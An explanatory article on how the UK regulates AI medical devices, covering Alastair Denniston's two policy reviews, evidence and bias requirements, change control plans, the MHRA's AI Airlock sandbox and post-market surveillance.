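# Alastair Denniston on regulating AI as a medical device in the UK

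## Denniston's role and how the UK regulates medical AI

Alastair Denniston is a British eye doctor and academic who has led two of the main reviews of how the United Kingdom regulates artificial intelligence in medicine. He is a consultant ophthalmologist at University Hospitals Birmingham, an NHS trust, and Professor of Regulatory Science and Innovation at the University of Birmingham. Regulatory science is the study of how to test medical products and oversee them once people use them. Denniston also directs a research centre, the Centre of Excellence for Regulatory Science in AI & Digital HealthTech (CERSI-AI), which is one of a network of such centres funded by Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency.

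Denniston has influenced policy mostly through two collective documents. In November 2022 the Regulatory Horizons Council, an expert committee that advises ministers on new technologies, published "The Regulation of Artificial Intelligence as a Medical Device" (the 2022 report), with Denniston as its lead. In September 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the UK, set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (the Commission), with Denniston as chair. The Commission produced 44 recommendations a year later. Neither body could change the law. The documents do not state Denniston's personal views, which he has set out elsewhere.

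Both reviews are about AI as a medical device (AIaMD), which is software that uses AI for a medical purpose and so falls under medical device law. In Great Britain, that law is the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, as amended (UK MDR 2002).

### When software counts as a device

Whether a program is a medical device depends on its intended purpose, which is the manufacturer's statement of what the program is for, who should use it and on whom. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare explains in its research and engagement report that an AI system probably qualifies as a device if the manufacturer intends it to perform a medical purpose. If not, data protection or consumer law may still apply. A company that sells a language model as a general writing aid has made no medical claim, but if it sells the same model to hospitals for choosing drug doses, the model is very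 likely a device.

Speech-transcription tools, which the NHS calls ambient voice technology, sit on this border. They record a consultation and turn it into notes or a letter. When the government launched the Commission, it said regulatory uncertainty was holding these tools back, according to the MHRA's *New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*. The MHRA has since issued guidance. Some of the tools are devices, but the rules do not cover some products "intended solely for transcription, summarising of clinical conversations, drafting letters", or for suggesting clinical codes, where a clinician reviews the result, according to the wording quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

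Such a tool falls outside device law because its maker makes no clinical claims for it and a clinician checks its output. The check is the less reliable of these conditions, since a tired doctor may sign a summary without reading it. If the summary omits a drug allergy, the patient can be harmed whatever the software's legal status. The MHRA advises users to consider carefully what information and practices safe deployment needs, which leaves hospitals and GP practices with work that device law would otherwise give to the manufacturer. Adding a feature that proposes a diagnosis from the conversation would almost certainly make the tool a device.

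### The route to market

The maker of a program that searches photographs of the retina for signs of diabetic eye disease starts by writing a few sentences on its intended purpose. The risk class follows from that statement. UK MDR 2002 has four classes for general medical devices: Class I for the lowest risk, then IIa, IIb and III. The intended purpose therefore makes the program a medical device and largely determines how much scrutiny it gets.

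Next, the manufacturer documents evidence that the program meets the "essential requirements", the law's general rules on safety and performance. Few of these rules are specific to AI. The 2022 report recommended that manufacturers show they had dealt with bias and with poor generalisability, which is when a model performs worse in new places and populations than in those where it was built and tested. The health minister, Baroness Merron (2025), replied for the government by letter in *The regulation of artificial intelligence as a medical device*. She said that the essential requirements already covered both problems and that guidance on them would follow.

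Who checks the evidence depends on the device's class. The maker of a Class I device generally declares that its own product complies, and nobody outside the company has to look at the file before the first sale. The Commission later criticised the weaknesses of this arrangement. Devices in the higher classes are assessed by an approved body, which the MHRA designates and supervises. The MHRA ordinarily does not test and approve medical software itself, although it does so for medicines. Some devices also enter the British market on a European approval.

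The maker must then register the product with the MHRA. Anyone can search the register for a device's risk class and its legal manufacturer or UK representative. The register may not include the device's intended purpose, so a patient could learn that an AI product is Class I but not what it is supposed to do. The law does not require manufacturers to publish the intended purpose, and Merron wrote in 2025 that the government had no plans to change this.

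Once a device is in use, the manufacturer is mainly responsible for post-market surveillance, which means collecting and reviewing data on the device's safety and performance. Clinicians and patients can report problems through the MHRA's Yellow Card scheme.

All this applies in England, Scotland and Wales. Northern Ireland follows the European Union's device regulations.

Reform of UK MDR 2002 began with a consultation in 2021. The main change now in force concerns the last of these steps, with new surveillance rules that took effect in June 2025 and put extra obligations on manufacturers to gather data from devices in use. Reform of the earlier steps has progressed much less. As of December 2026, the MHRA plans to open a consultation in 2027 on the tests for whether an AI product is a device and which class it belongs to. A new approach to managing changes in a device after approval had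 got as far as a promise of draft guidance by December 2026. The government has accepted a recommendation for stronger enforcement powers, including fines for manufacturers who break the rules, but has yet to enact it.

### Two reports and two government replies

The 2022 report made 15 recommendations. The government replied on 10 March 2025, after a change of governing party. In her letter, Merron acknowledged that generative AI had emerged since the report and said she had asked officials to discuss a separate review of it with the Council.

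She accepted ten recommendations outright and five "in principle". The five were:

- long-term funding for the MHRA's work on AI;
- evidence, before each local deployment, that a device will probably perform safely in that hospital;
- systems for improving models inside the NHS's secure data environments;
- contracts that include a "plan B" in case a device has to be withdrawn;
- a public register of every AI device, with a plain English summary of its intended use.

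Each of these would have cost money, affected NHS purchasing and operations, or required new law. The ten recommendations accepted in full required less, and several of the acceptances amounted to saying that existing law, or guidance then in preparation, already did what the Council wanted. The response on surveillance had more substance, because new legislation was about to take effect.

The government's second reply came much faster. The Commission published its 44 recommendations on 10 September 2026, and the government accepted all of them 26 days later, on 6 October. The MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026) gives initial next steps for each. The draft guidance on changes and the 2027 consultation have dates. Staged authorisation would let hospitals use a device first under close supervision, and more widely once real-world evidence supports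 it, but the government has committed only to "exploring" pathways for this, according to the MHRA's *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026). A roadmap with timelines and responsibilities for all 44 recommendations is due by spring 2027. For now, companies developing devices know the general direction of the rules but not much about when they will change.

### How the Commission worked

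The MHRA named twelve commissioners at the launch on 26 September 2025. Denniston's deputy was Henrietta Hughes, a GP and the Patient Safety Commissioner for England. The others included academics, heads of health organisations, the legal scholar Richard Susskind and two Americans, one of whom runs clinical innovation at a large hospital system in Connecticut. The commissioners first met on 15 October and planned to meet monthly.

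Four working groups advised them. One brought together Whitehall departments and national regulators, and another included the governments and health bodies of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. A health systems group included hospitals, medical royal colleges and patient representatives, and a technology group consisted mostly of companies.

The MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) reports that the evidence came from more than 12,000 people, who contributed in very different ways. A public call for evidence drew 761 responses, according to the summary by the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. The Health Foundation, a health policy charity, and the pollster Ipsos held workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. National Voices, a coalition of health charities, ran online focus groups to reach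 people whom consultations tend to miss. The Commission's research and engagement report also lists roundtables with professional bodies, and two on liability that the trade association techUK and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research institute, helped to run. These activities account for far fewer than 12,000 people, so most of the total presumably answered a survey or a poll.

HTN reported that 73 percent of respondents disagreed that the current framework is sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, and that 61 percent found the present requirements for clinical evidence insufficient. These respondents were probably the people who answered the call for evidence. If so, they had chosen to write to a body set up to redesign the framework. Their dissatisfaction matters, but it doesn't measure opinion in the country or even in the health service. The workshops and the representative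 polling are better evidence of what the public wants. Overall, the Commission's research found broad support for AI in healthcare, provided there are strong safety standards, meaningful human oversight, and openness about when a patient's care involves AI.

### How independent the Commission was

The MHRA describes the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare as independent. The MHRA also established and hosted the Commission and supplied its secretariat. According to the Commission, the MHRA commissioned its research and oversaw delivery of the work too. Lawrence Tallon, the MHRA's chief executive, chaired the Whitehall working group. Paul Goldsmith, an MHRA non-executive director, is on the attendance list in the Commission's *Summary minutes* of its first meeting. One commissioner, Cathie Sudlow, welcomed her appointment to "this MHRA-led Commission".

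The brief, too, was weighted towards faster adoption and left little room to consider slowing down. The launch announcement referred to making the NHS the most AI-enabled health system in the world and to safely speeding up access to new technology.

The launch announcement promised experts from companies "like Google and Microsoft", but none of the twelve commissioners it named had a post at either. Those companies joined through the technology working group. The MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026) lists about thirty member organisations for the group, including Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft AI, Apple, Anthropic and Palantir, but no patient organisation. Neil Lawrence, a commissioner who chaired the group, is DeepMind Professor of Machine Learning at Cambridge and chief scientist at Trent AI.

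The smaller companies on the list arguably had more at stake. Heidi AI sells a transcription tool, a type of product whose legal status the Commission had to help clarify. Skin Analytics and Brainomix make diagnostic AI that the new rules would govern. Newton's Tree monitors AI systems in NHS hospitals, and its chief executive called the emphasis on continuous monitoring in the Commission's recommendations "exactly right". He may well be correct, since a company that watches these systems every day knows how they go wrong, but his company also stands to win business.

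The official response to these concerns is that commissioners and working group members were not paid for their work, and that the final report of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) includes an annex of declared interests. Non-payment is weak evidence of impartiality in someone whose employer has a product to sell. The recommendations are better evidence, because a commission captured by industry would not be expected to propose fines for manufacturers and a public, searchable record of adverse incidents. But the MHRA sponsored the report and would gain powers from it, so the doubt about its role is harder to dismiss than the doubt about the companies.

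### What Denniston argues in his own name

Denniston calls himself an "AI realist", meaning that he is neither an enthusiast nor afraid of the technology. In Digital Health's *Alastair Denniston* (2026), a February interview, he said that the overlap between what the health service needs, what AI can do and what the system is ready for was still "fairly modest". He says AI products should be judged like anything else in medicine, by whether they are ready, safe, effective and inclusive. But he thinks two problems are much stronger in AI than in most technologies. A model trained on unrepresentative data can spread its bias at scale. AI can also be brittle, performing better than a human at first but getting worse as the data it receives drift away from the data it learned from.

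Denniston wants regulation to be "safe, fast and trusted". He discussed each word in *Professor Alastair Denniston*, a guest article that the MHRA published in November 2025, and presented them as guiding principles rather than a detailed plan. He takes safety to mean risk in proportion to benefit, because neither medicine nor crossing a road can be absolutely safe. He thinks trust has to be earned, partly by reporting openly on problems that appear once a product is in routine use.

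"Fast" is the contentious one. Denniston argues that delay can itself cause harm, because patients go without a better test and small companies run out of money while they wait. He wrote that a failure to innovate can endanger patients as much as a failure to regulate. The argument holds only where the new product is better than what it replaces, which he more or less grants. He told Digital Health that some existing tests are so accurate that AI probably wouldn't help, while others are poor enough that an imperfect AI would be a clear gain. A regulator who accepts his reasoning still has to find out which case applies to each device before many patients depend on the answer.

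## What evidence an AI device should have before it reaches patients

The maker of the retinal program described earlier normally starts by testing it on photographs the company already holds. A good result shows that the program works on patients and cameras like those in the collection, but the patients and cameras at the hospitals that buy it may be different. The 2022 report found very little evidence on how safe medical AI was outside pilot studies. It also warned that an undetected error in a national screening programme could harm people for months or years. Recommendations 4, 5 and 7 therefore call for manufacturers to provide more than a good result on their own data.

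### Performance across groups of patients

In Recommendation 4, the Council demands evidence on poor generalisability and bias. Bias here means that a model works less well for some groups than for others. According to the report, it has two common causes. The data used to train and test the model may include few people from a group, which the report calls "health data poverty", or the data may reflect human prejudice. If doctors used to miss heart attacks in women, for instance, a model trained on their diagnoses will probably miss them too, and adding more records of the same kind won't fix this.

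The Council wanted "safety for all" and not just "safety on average". In an invented example, the retinal program's sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom it correctly identifies, is 91 percent in nine-tenths of those people and 81 percent in the remaining tenth, who belong to an ethnic minority. The average is 90 percent (0.9 × 91 + 0.1 × 81). But out of 10,000 people with the disease, the program misses 810 of the 9,000 in the larger group and 190 of the 1,000 in the smaller one, so it is about twice as likely to miss the disease in a patient from the smaller group.

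A maker could overlook this gap in good faith. If its test set included 300 people with the disease, only about 30 would come from the smaller group. If the program found 24 of those 30, or 80 percent, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 61 to 92 percent. With so few people, the maker couldn't tell whether the program was worse for that group. To find out, the maker would have to recruit far more people from the smaller group than an ordinary sample includes. That costs money, and a company has little reason to spend it unless a regulator asks.

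"Safety for all" also needs a point of comparison to work as a rule. If human graders now catch 80 percent of disease in the larger group and 75 percent in the smaller, the program would improve care for both groups but double the gap between them. The MHRA reports that the public workshops produced the principle that AI should not result in worse care for any group, and the program would meet it. In their foreword to the Commission's report, Denniston and his deputy, Henrietta Hughes, want AI to reduce inequality gaps, which the program would not do. The public's principle seems the better condition for approval, because refusing the program would leave the smaller group with the poorer service it has now. The gap would still be a reason to require the maker to collect more data.

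The Council wanted the evidence on bias to go into the technical file, the documents that an approved body examines. It also wanted others to ask for this evidence, including hospitals and the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use. When Merron accepted the recommendation, she relied on the existing duty to make a product sufficiently safe for its intended population under normal conditions of use. A maker could arguably meet that duty with the 90 percent average, so it matters a lot whether the guidance she promised calls for separate results for each group.

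### The data behind the model

Denniston has also worked on this problem as a researcher, as a co-author of STANDING Together, an international project on diversity in health datasets. *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024) reports the project's 29 recommendations. The team drafted proposals from a systematic review and a survey, then ran a Delphi study, in which participants vote on proposals over several rounds and the organisers revise them in between. The 194 participants, from 25 countries, voted on 32 draft items in three online rounds and a meeting in person. More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to the project, including those who took part in a public consultation and interviews.

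Some recommendations are for the people who compile datasets, who should document who is in the data and who is missing, how they collected it, and its known limitations. The rest are for those who use the data to build or test a model. They should identify in advance which groups are most at risk of poor performance or harm in the intended setting, check how the model does for each, and report any shortfall and what they did about it. The paper argues that every dataset has limitations, so a developer should worry more about a dataset with none listed than about one with a long list.

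The recommendations come from a Delphi study, so they reflect what informed people agree on and don't establish that models built this way turn out fairer. They aren't binding, but the MHRA could use them as they stand to set what a manufacturer has to document.

### How far users can interpret the output

Under Recommendation 5, the manufacturer should make its device as interpretable as it can and state openly how far a user can interpret and question an output. The recommendation doesn't require that a doctor be able to follow the model's reasoning.

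Some retinal programs might mark the spot on the photograph that led to a warning, while others give only a score. If the spot is marked, a doctor can look at it and see, for example, a smudge on the lens. Otherwise she can only accept the warning or ignore it. The mark also helps after a mistake, because investigators who can see what the model responded to have a better chance of finding out whether the mistake will happen again.

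Banning opaque models would go too far, since an opaque model that has proved accurate may serve patients better than a transparent one that misses disease. Explanations can also mislead, because a circle drawn around the wrong spot could easily make a doctor more confident in a wrong answer. Healthcare professionals who answered the Commission's call for evidence were worried about over-reliance on AI, according to the MHRA's (2026) summary of responses. Information on interpretability is therefore useful alongside evidence of performance but cannot replace it.

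Merron also accepted this recommendation. Manufacturers must already take account of the "state of the art", meaning generally accepted good practice, and of how much the intended user understands. She added that the MHRA's Project Glassbox would produce guidance on the safety of the human and the AI working as a team.

### Proof at the hospital that will use the device

A program can do well in all these tests and still do badly at a particular hospital, perhaps because the cameras there are older or the patients sicker. Under recommendation 7, the manufacturer would work with each hospital before deployment to provide evidence that the device is likely to perform safely there.

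The 2022 report suggests several ways to get this evidence. The easiest is to cite results from hospitals with similar patients and equipment. The next easiest is to run the program on the hospital's own past photographs and compare its answers with the recorded diagnoses. This should reveal problems with the local cameras or mix of patients, but it will miss some, because archived images may be clearer than those taken in a busy clinic and the recorded diagnoses may be wrong.

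In a silent trial, the program runs on new photographs as they come in, but nobody treating the patients sees its output. Human graders carry on as usual, and the hospital compares the two sets of results afterwards. Without affecting anyone's care, a silent trial can catch practical failures that wouldn't show up in a test on archived photographs, such as a data feed that drops every tenth image. But because doctors don't see the output, the trial can't show what they would do with it. A program that is right 95 percent of the time in a silent trial may do harm in use if doctors stop looking carefully at the photographs.

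Merron accepted only the principle. She wrote that the law already requires makers to design devices for the environment where they will be used, and that the problem is not unique to AI. But she conceded that AI products may be more sensitive than others to local differences in infrastructure and patients, which is roughly the Council's argument. She offered best-practice guidance on staged deployment and on-site validation, which leaves open who pays for the validation and whether a hospital may skip it.

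### Devices that nobody outside the company checks

This evidence is less useful if nobody outside the company reviews it, and Class I devices don't require outside review. HTN reports that the Commission found many AI products are in Class I because their makers declared them to be, and that the risks and benefits to patients are poorly understood as a result. Some of these products may need more oversight before deployment than self-registration provides.

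The arrangement is circular because the maker writes the intended purpose, which largely determines the device's class, and the class determines whether an outsider examines what the maker wrote. A company may, without necessarily being dishonest, describe its software as helping a doctor to organise information, and so land in a lower class than a rival that describes much the same software as detecting disease.

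The Commission wants an updated definition of a medical device, so that makers and hospitals can more easily tell which software qualifies. It also wants a new classification system that accounts for clinical risk and the device's whole lifecycle, addresses the known weaknesses of self-declared Class I, and keeps requirements light for products that really are low-risk. The solution is to regulate by function. A regulator would look at what the software does with a patient's data and what happens if it gets the answer wrong, and would give less weight to the maker's description. Two programs that sort chest X-rays by urgency would then face the same scrutiny, even if their makers called one a diagnostic aid and the other a scheduling tool. Function is harder to pin down for a large language model, which can draft a letter and suggest a drug dose in the same conversation.

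Industry has asked for some of the same things. techUK called for clearer guidance on classification and a "dual-lane approach" to separate lower-risk from higher-risk uses. It also relayed its members' warning that very restrictive reforms may not work unless the MHRA has the capacity to handle the AI products on their way. That seems right, because each product that moves up from Class I would need an approved body with the staff and expertise to assess it, and a long queue would delay good products along with bad ones.

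Classification was the Commission's first recommendation, but until the MHRA's 2027 consultation leads to new law, makers can carry on declaring.

### Whether to accept less evidence at first

Reclassification would require more evidence for some devices before approval. The Council and the Commission also proposed approving certain devices with less evidence, on condition that more follows. Their reason is that some evidence doesn't exist until people use the device. An affordable trial won't reliably catch an error that affects one patient in 50,000, and a silent trial won't show how clinicians respond to the program after six months of using it.

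Recommendation 6 of the 2022 report was for faster access, with more of the evidence coming after deployment. The MHRA could offer "provisional registration" to appropriate technologies, and NICE could recognise an early deployment route. A special access pathway would serve products that were a high priority for the NHS and already had enough safety data to justify speed. Merron accepted the recommendation but didn't mention provisional registration. Her reply was about the new surveillance rules and the Innovative Devices Access Pathway, a pilot running since 2023 for products that meet an unmet need in the NHS.

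The Commission's version is staged authorisation, in which a device is used under supervision before it gets fuller permission. The MHRA compared it to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. According to HTN, the early users could be healthcare providers that can show they are ready for AI, working in partnership with the maker. They would apply extra risk controls and gather the evidence needed for full authorisation. For example, three hospitals might use the retinal program for a year while a human grader checks every photograph.

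Much depends on whether hospitals are ready to use the device. The Commission wants health departments to develop a toolbox that helps providers assess their own readiness. But a hospital that wants a new product and judges its own fitness to use it is in much the same position as a company that declares its own device compliant, so someone else ought to check the hospital's fitness, at least for this purpose.

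The government is still only exploring staged routes, so no rule yet sets how many patients a device must be used on before it moves up a stage, or how many errors would end the experiment. Learner drivers, by comparison, take a standard test with a published pass mark.

Most people who answered the call for evidence wanted the requirements changed, and many wanted them tougher. HTN reported that 61 percent found the clinical evidence requirements insufficient. In the MHRA summary, the share was between 57 and 65 percent in every group it compared, including industry. However, all 761 respondents chose to take part, and they could skip any question.

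Respondents were asked whether the framework was sufficient on clinical evidence. A patient who thinks the bar is too low could disagree, but so could a company that finds the requirements vague. The answers on innovation suggest that the groups did mean different things, since 77 percent of patients and members of the public called the framework too loose or somewhat loose, while 65 percent of industry respondents called it restrictive to some degree. Staged authorisation offers something to both sides, which may explain its appeal to a Commission that had to listen to both.

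### The risk to the first patients

When the Commission's report came out, Denniston said that any innovation "needs to earn its place and earn our trust". Under staged authorisation, part of the evidence for a device comes from its use on real patients, some of whom may be harmed by mistakes that a longer trial would have caught. A medical royal college said in its response to the call for evidence that "speed of implementation cannot be prioritised over safety".

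The main defence of a staged route is supervision, which works well when the supervisor can see the software's errors. A grader who checks every photograph will catch most of the disease the software misses. But if the software predicts which patients will deteriorate next week, nobody can check the prediction when it is made. A staged route therefore suits products whose output can be checked immediately much better than it suits predictive ones.

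Small early stages also give less reassurance than they seem to. If a device handles 1,000 patients without a serious error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the usual statistical rule of thumb. Across a million patients, that rate would mean 3,000 serious errors. The limits should therefore loosen in steps, as the evidence grows.

The first patients will probably be at the hospitals best prepared for AI, which are likely to be large and well funded, with good data systems. If these patients differ from those of a small rural hospital, the later stages will apply evidence of safety for some people to everyone. The Council's "safety for all" would require the early sites to include less typical hospitals, even though these will find it harder to show they are ready.

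Staged authorisation would still make the first patients safer than they are today if it covered self-declared Class I products, which can now go on sale everywhere at once without outside supervision. If it covered only products that would otherwise have waited for full assessment, the first patients would get earlier access but bear more risk.

### Whether local proof slows adoption

Companies tend to make the opposite complaint, that the NHS already asks for too much proof too many times. techUK criticised "duplicative assurance and procurement burdens across the NHS" and wants a single assessment to be accepted everywhere in the service. Recommendation 7 could make this worse. If a hundred hospitals each demanded a silent trial, a small company might go out of business long before completing them all, which is the kind of harm from delay that Denniston warns about.

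One answer to such complaints is that trust speeds up innovation. ai@cam's *Reflections on the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), a blog post from the University of Cambridge, argues that much of the innovation people hope for cannot happen without trustworthy institutions to regulate and evaluate AI. That is plausible in general, but a hospital could accept it and still not know whether to repeat a test that a neighbouring hospital has just finished.

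It would be better to separate the evidence that applies to every hospital from the evidence that depends on local conditions. How the model was built and how it performs across ethnic groups don't change between Leeds and Cardiff, so a hospital should be able to rely on someone else's assessment of them. The Council's proposal that makers' evidence on bias be available for sharing with other safety bodies would help. The state of the cameras and the mix of patients vary between hospitals, but a test on the hospital's own past images will often be enough to check both. A silent trial could then be kept for cases where a mistake would be serious or the hospital is unlike any that has used the product before.

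## Changing and monitoring an AI device after approval

All this evidence is about one version of the retinal program, which its maker tested on the photographs hospitals were taking at the time. A year later, the program or the kind of photographs hospitals take may have changed.

Some makers retrain a model on new photographs, test it and release it as version 2. The model stays fixed between releases, so a regulator can examine version 2 before patients depend on it. A model that keeps learning in use is harder to check. If the retinal program adjusted itself whenever a human grader corrected it, it would change from day to day, and two hospitals that bought the same product would soon have different models. A run of mistaken corrections could make the program worse without anyone having decided to change it.

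Drift happens when the model stays the same but the patients or equipment change. A hospital might buy new cameras or start screening younger people, and the model would then miss more disease. The maker may not find out, because the hospital chose the cameras.

Tools built on large language models complicate this further, because the maker often rents the underlying model from another company. Developers told the regulator that changes in such a model are hard to link to a particular date or event, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

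A one-time approval fits none of these cases. It does not cover updated versions, and for a model that keeps learning it is out of date within days. After drift, it still covers the right model, but it was based on conditions that no longer hold. HTN reported that the Commission also said models need regular upkeep and that the current framework makes this difficult. If every update needs a new review, a maker has a reason not to update an ageing model.

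The maker of a higher-class device must currently work out whether a change is "significant". If it is, the approved body may have to assess the device again. The guidance on this is old, and approved bodies often decide case by case. Panakeia, a company whose software reads slides of bowel tissue, compared two versions of its product for the MHRA. The newer version performed better and had the same intended purpose, decision logic and risk class, but the MHRA concluded that current guidance doesn't make clear when such an improvement counts as non-significant. A maker who is unsure may delay a good update by resubmitting everything, or may release a risky update without submitting it for assessment.

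### What a change control plan contains

With a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), the maker and the approved body settle these questions before anyone makes the change. The plan for the retinal program would start with a list of permitted changes, such as retraining on new NHS photographs or adding support for two named cameras. Adding glaucoma detection would change the program's intended purpose, so it would need a new assessment.

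The plan would also set out the test method, including how many photographs the maker must use, how many must come from each group of patients and who decides the correct diagnosis. It should keep the test photographs out of training and limit how often the maker can test on them, because a maker that tries twenty versions on the same photographs will probably find one that passes by luck.

The plan then sets the acceptance thresholds that an update must meet. It also covers who signs off the new version for release, what hospitals are told about it, and whether a few of them receive it first.

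Finally, the plan specifies what would make the maker withdraw an update and how quickly hospitals would return to the previous version. Returning is easy only if the maker has kept the old version working. If the old version is faulty too, the hospital needs people who can grade photographs. That need is the argument for the "plan B" that the Council wanted in contracts.

In 2023 the MHRA, the US Food and Drug Administration and Health Canada agreed five guiding principles for these plans. A plan should be focused and bounded, naming specific changes that stay within the original intended purpose. It should be based on risk, including the combined risk of many small changes, and on evidence that the benefits continue to outweigh the risks. It should be transparent to users and patients. It should also take account of the product's whole life, so that what the maker learns from use feeds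 into later changes. The principles aren't binding and don't set pass marks, so the maker and the approved body still have to agree on those, which is the hardest part.

Plans suit models that change in versions. A maker could use one for a continuously learning model by collecting the graders' corrections, retraining the model offline and releasing the result as a new version. The model would learn more slowly, but someone would test each version before use. A plan can also set how far performance may drift downwards before the maker has to retrain the model, though nobody can approve the drift itself in advance.

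### The draft rules

UK law doesn't yet provide for these plans. The draft Medical Devices (Amendment) Regulations 2026 would let makers define certain software changes in advance and skip repeated assessment for changes that stay within an approved plan, according to Medilink South West's *Draft Medical Devices (amendment) Regulations 2026*. The law firm DAC Beachcroft says adoption is proposed for December 2026 and expects the regulations to take effect in June 2027.

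The MHRA has also promised draft guidance on changes to AI devices by December 2026 (Healthcare Today, *Government accepts doctor-led AI use in healthcare recommendations in full*, 2026). The agency's sandbox team recommended that guidance cover the scope of permitted changes, their triggers, acceptance criteria, version control, reverting to an earlier version and the link with surveillance.

The draft regulations have a large gap: the MHRA notes that the provisions on plans apply only to products that an approved body oversees, which leaves out Class I. That makes some sense, since a Class I maker has no outside reviewer with whom to agree a plan. But the many companies that declare their own AI products to be Class I could keep updating their models with no plan and no outside check, while a competitor in Class IIa has to write down its pass marks and keep to them. Until the MHRA reforms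 classification, the new rules on changes will give makers another reason to understate what their software does so that it stays in Class I.

### An update that helps most patients and harms some

Suppose the maker of the retinal program retrains it under a plan, using new photographs that come mostly from hospitals treating few patients from the smaller group. As a result, sensitivity rises from 91 to 93.5 percent in the larger group and falls from 81 to 78 percent in the smaller.

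| Group | People with the disease | Missed by the version in use | Missed by the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger | 9,000 | 810 | 585 |
| Smaller | 1,000 | 190 | 220 |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 1,000 | 805 |

Average sensitivity rises from 90 to about 92 percent (0.9 × 93.5 + 0.1 × 78 = 91.95). The update passes if the plan requires only an average of at least 90 percent, but fails if the plan also requires at least 80 percent in each group.

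Stopping the update means missing more disease overall, because the update would have found disease in 225 more people in the larger group and missed it in only 30 more in the smaller. The best argument for stopping it is that the maker can usually collect more photographs from the smaller group and try again, while patients still have the existing version. This argument is weaker if the maker tries several times and can't fix the problem.

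Whether an update meets the public workshops' principle that AI should not worsen care for any group depends on what it is compared with. The updated program still performs better than the human graders in the earlier example for both groups, but it performs worse than the version in use for the smaller group. The version in use seems the right comparison, since it provides the care those patients would lose. But if each update could lower performance for a group by one percentage point, five updates could lower it by five, so the plan also needs a fixed minimum.

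Testing whether a program meets the minimum also requires enough patients. If the test includes only 100 people with the disease from the smaller group, a program with a true sensitivity of 78 percent will score 80 percent or higher about one time in three. With 1,000, that falls to about one in fifteen.

### What the AI Airlock tested

The MHRA has tested such plans in the AI Airlock, its regulatory sandbox, where the agency and developers use real products to see how current and possible rules work. Phase 2 ran from April 2025 to March 2026. The MHRA chose seven products from 51 applications and studied intended purpose, changes and surveillance, and the performance of AI in laboratory diagnosis. Three products went through data tests and an expert workshop, while the other four took part only in workshops. Even the "real-world" tests used past or synthetic data, and the results were not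 used in patients' care, so the tests are better evidence of how the software behaves than of how it affects patients.

NHS England's plan for Safe Summarisation, a language-model tool that drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital, covered changes to the instructions given to the model, the reference data, the underlying model and the monitoring settings. Each kind of change had its own triggers, required evidence and human sign-off. NHS England monitored the tool with measures such as how often it invented facts or left things out, and used the same measures to decide whether an update could go ahead. An update that missed a threshold was blocked automatically or by its reviewers.

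Using the same measures for both purposes is a good idea because it stops a maker from choosing easier ones on release day. In the test, replacing the underlying model could be a major or a minor change, depending on how closely the new model resembled the old. A second language model that graded the summaries did not provide enough assurance by itself, and clinicians had to calibrate the automatic scores. NHS England also had the health service's shared data platform, which a small company might not. The plan works on paper and in a data system, but it has not yet been tested over years of actual updates.

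The MHRA also concluded that thresholds should reflect what matters clinically as well as what statistics can detect. A maker with a million photographs could detect a fall in sensitivity too small to matter to patients, while a serious fall could go unnoticed if the disease is rare. Eye2Gene, a tool for inherited eye disease, faces this second problem because it has few patients to learn from and genetic tests are inconclusive in many of them. Workshop participants preferred a measure that combined the number of errors with their seriousness, because a misspelt street name and a wrong drug dose shouldn't count equally.

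TORTUS is a tool that turns consultations into notes. Without active safeguards, about 39 percent of its real-world notes showed signs of output beyond the tool's intended purpose. With safeguards on, 20 percent still did. A transcription tool could therefore start functioning as a medical device without its maker changing the intended purpose, and a disclaimer wouldn't prevent this.

Pre-release tests can easily prepare a product for problems that don't arise in ordinary use. One of TORTUS's safeguards worked well in the laboratory but had no significant effect in real conditions, because the company had designed it to resist attempts to manipulate the model and ordinary users weren't making any.

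Users' behaviour changes too. Workshop participants expected clinicians to check a tool's output less carefully once it had been right for months. They suggested tracking how long clinicians spend reviewing a note and how much they edit it, although a short review may only mean that the note was good. DeepX, which makes a tool for sorting skin lesions, raised the related case of a planned reduction in how often a clinician must confirm the tool's output. This might raise the risk to patients without any change to the model, so a regulator who looked only for changes in the software would miss it.

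Phase 3 has three years of funding from April 2026. It will focus on surveillance and the safe management of devices throughout their lives, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). Denniston called its priorities "an early sign of that shift in practice", Healthcare Today reported. Phase 2 participants liked the programme, but their most consistent request was for clearer guidance from it.

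### How to find errors in routine use

Traditional surveillance depends heavily on someone noticing that something has gone wrong. That works when an infusion pump stops. But when the retinal program misses disease, the patient goes home with a normal result and nobody knows there is anything to report to the Yellow Card scheme, though the patient may find out years later.

Somebody therefore has to look for missed cases. Suppose a hospital uses the program to clear 17,000 people in a year, and 100 of them have disease that the program missed. If human graders recheck 500 of the cleared photographs at random, they should find about three missed cases. If the program started missing twice as many, they should find about six, but they could also find six by chance when the program hasn't changed. If thirty hospitals each rechecked 100 photographs and pooled the results, they would expect about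 18 missed cases normally and 35 after the program got worse. That difference is much easier to distinguish from chance, and each hospital would have fewer photographs to recheck.

Pooling could still hide a fault at one site. To help catch it, the hospital could chart how many patients the program flags each week. A sudden fall after new cameras arrive would be a good reason to check whether the program was missing disease, though it wouldn't prove that it was.

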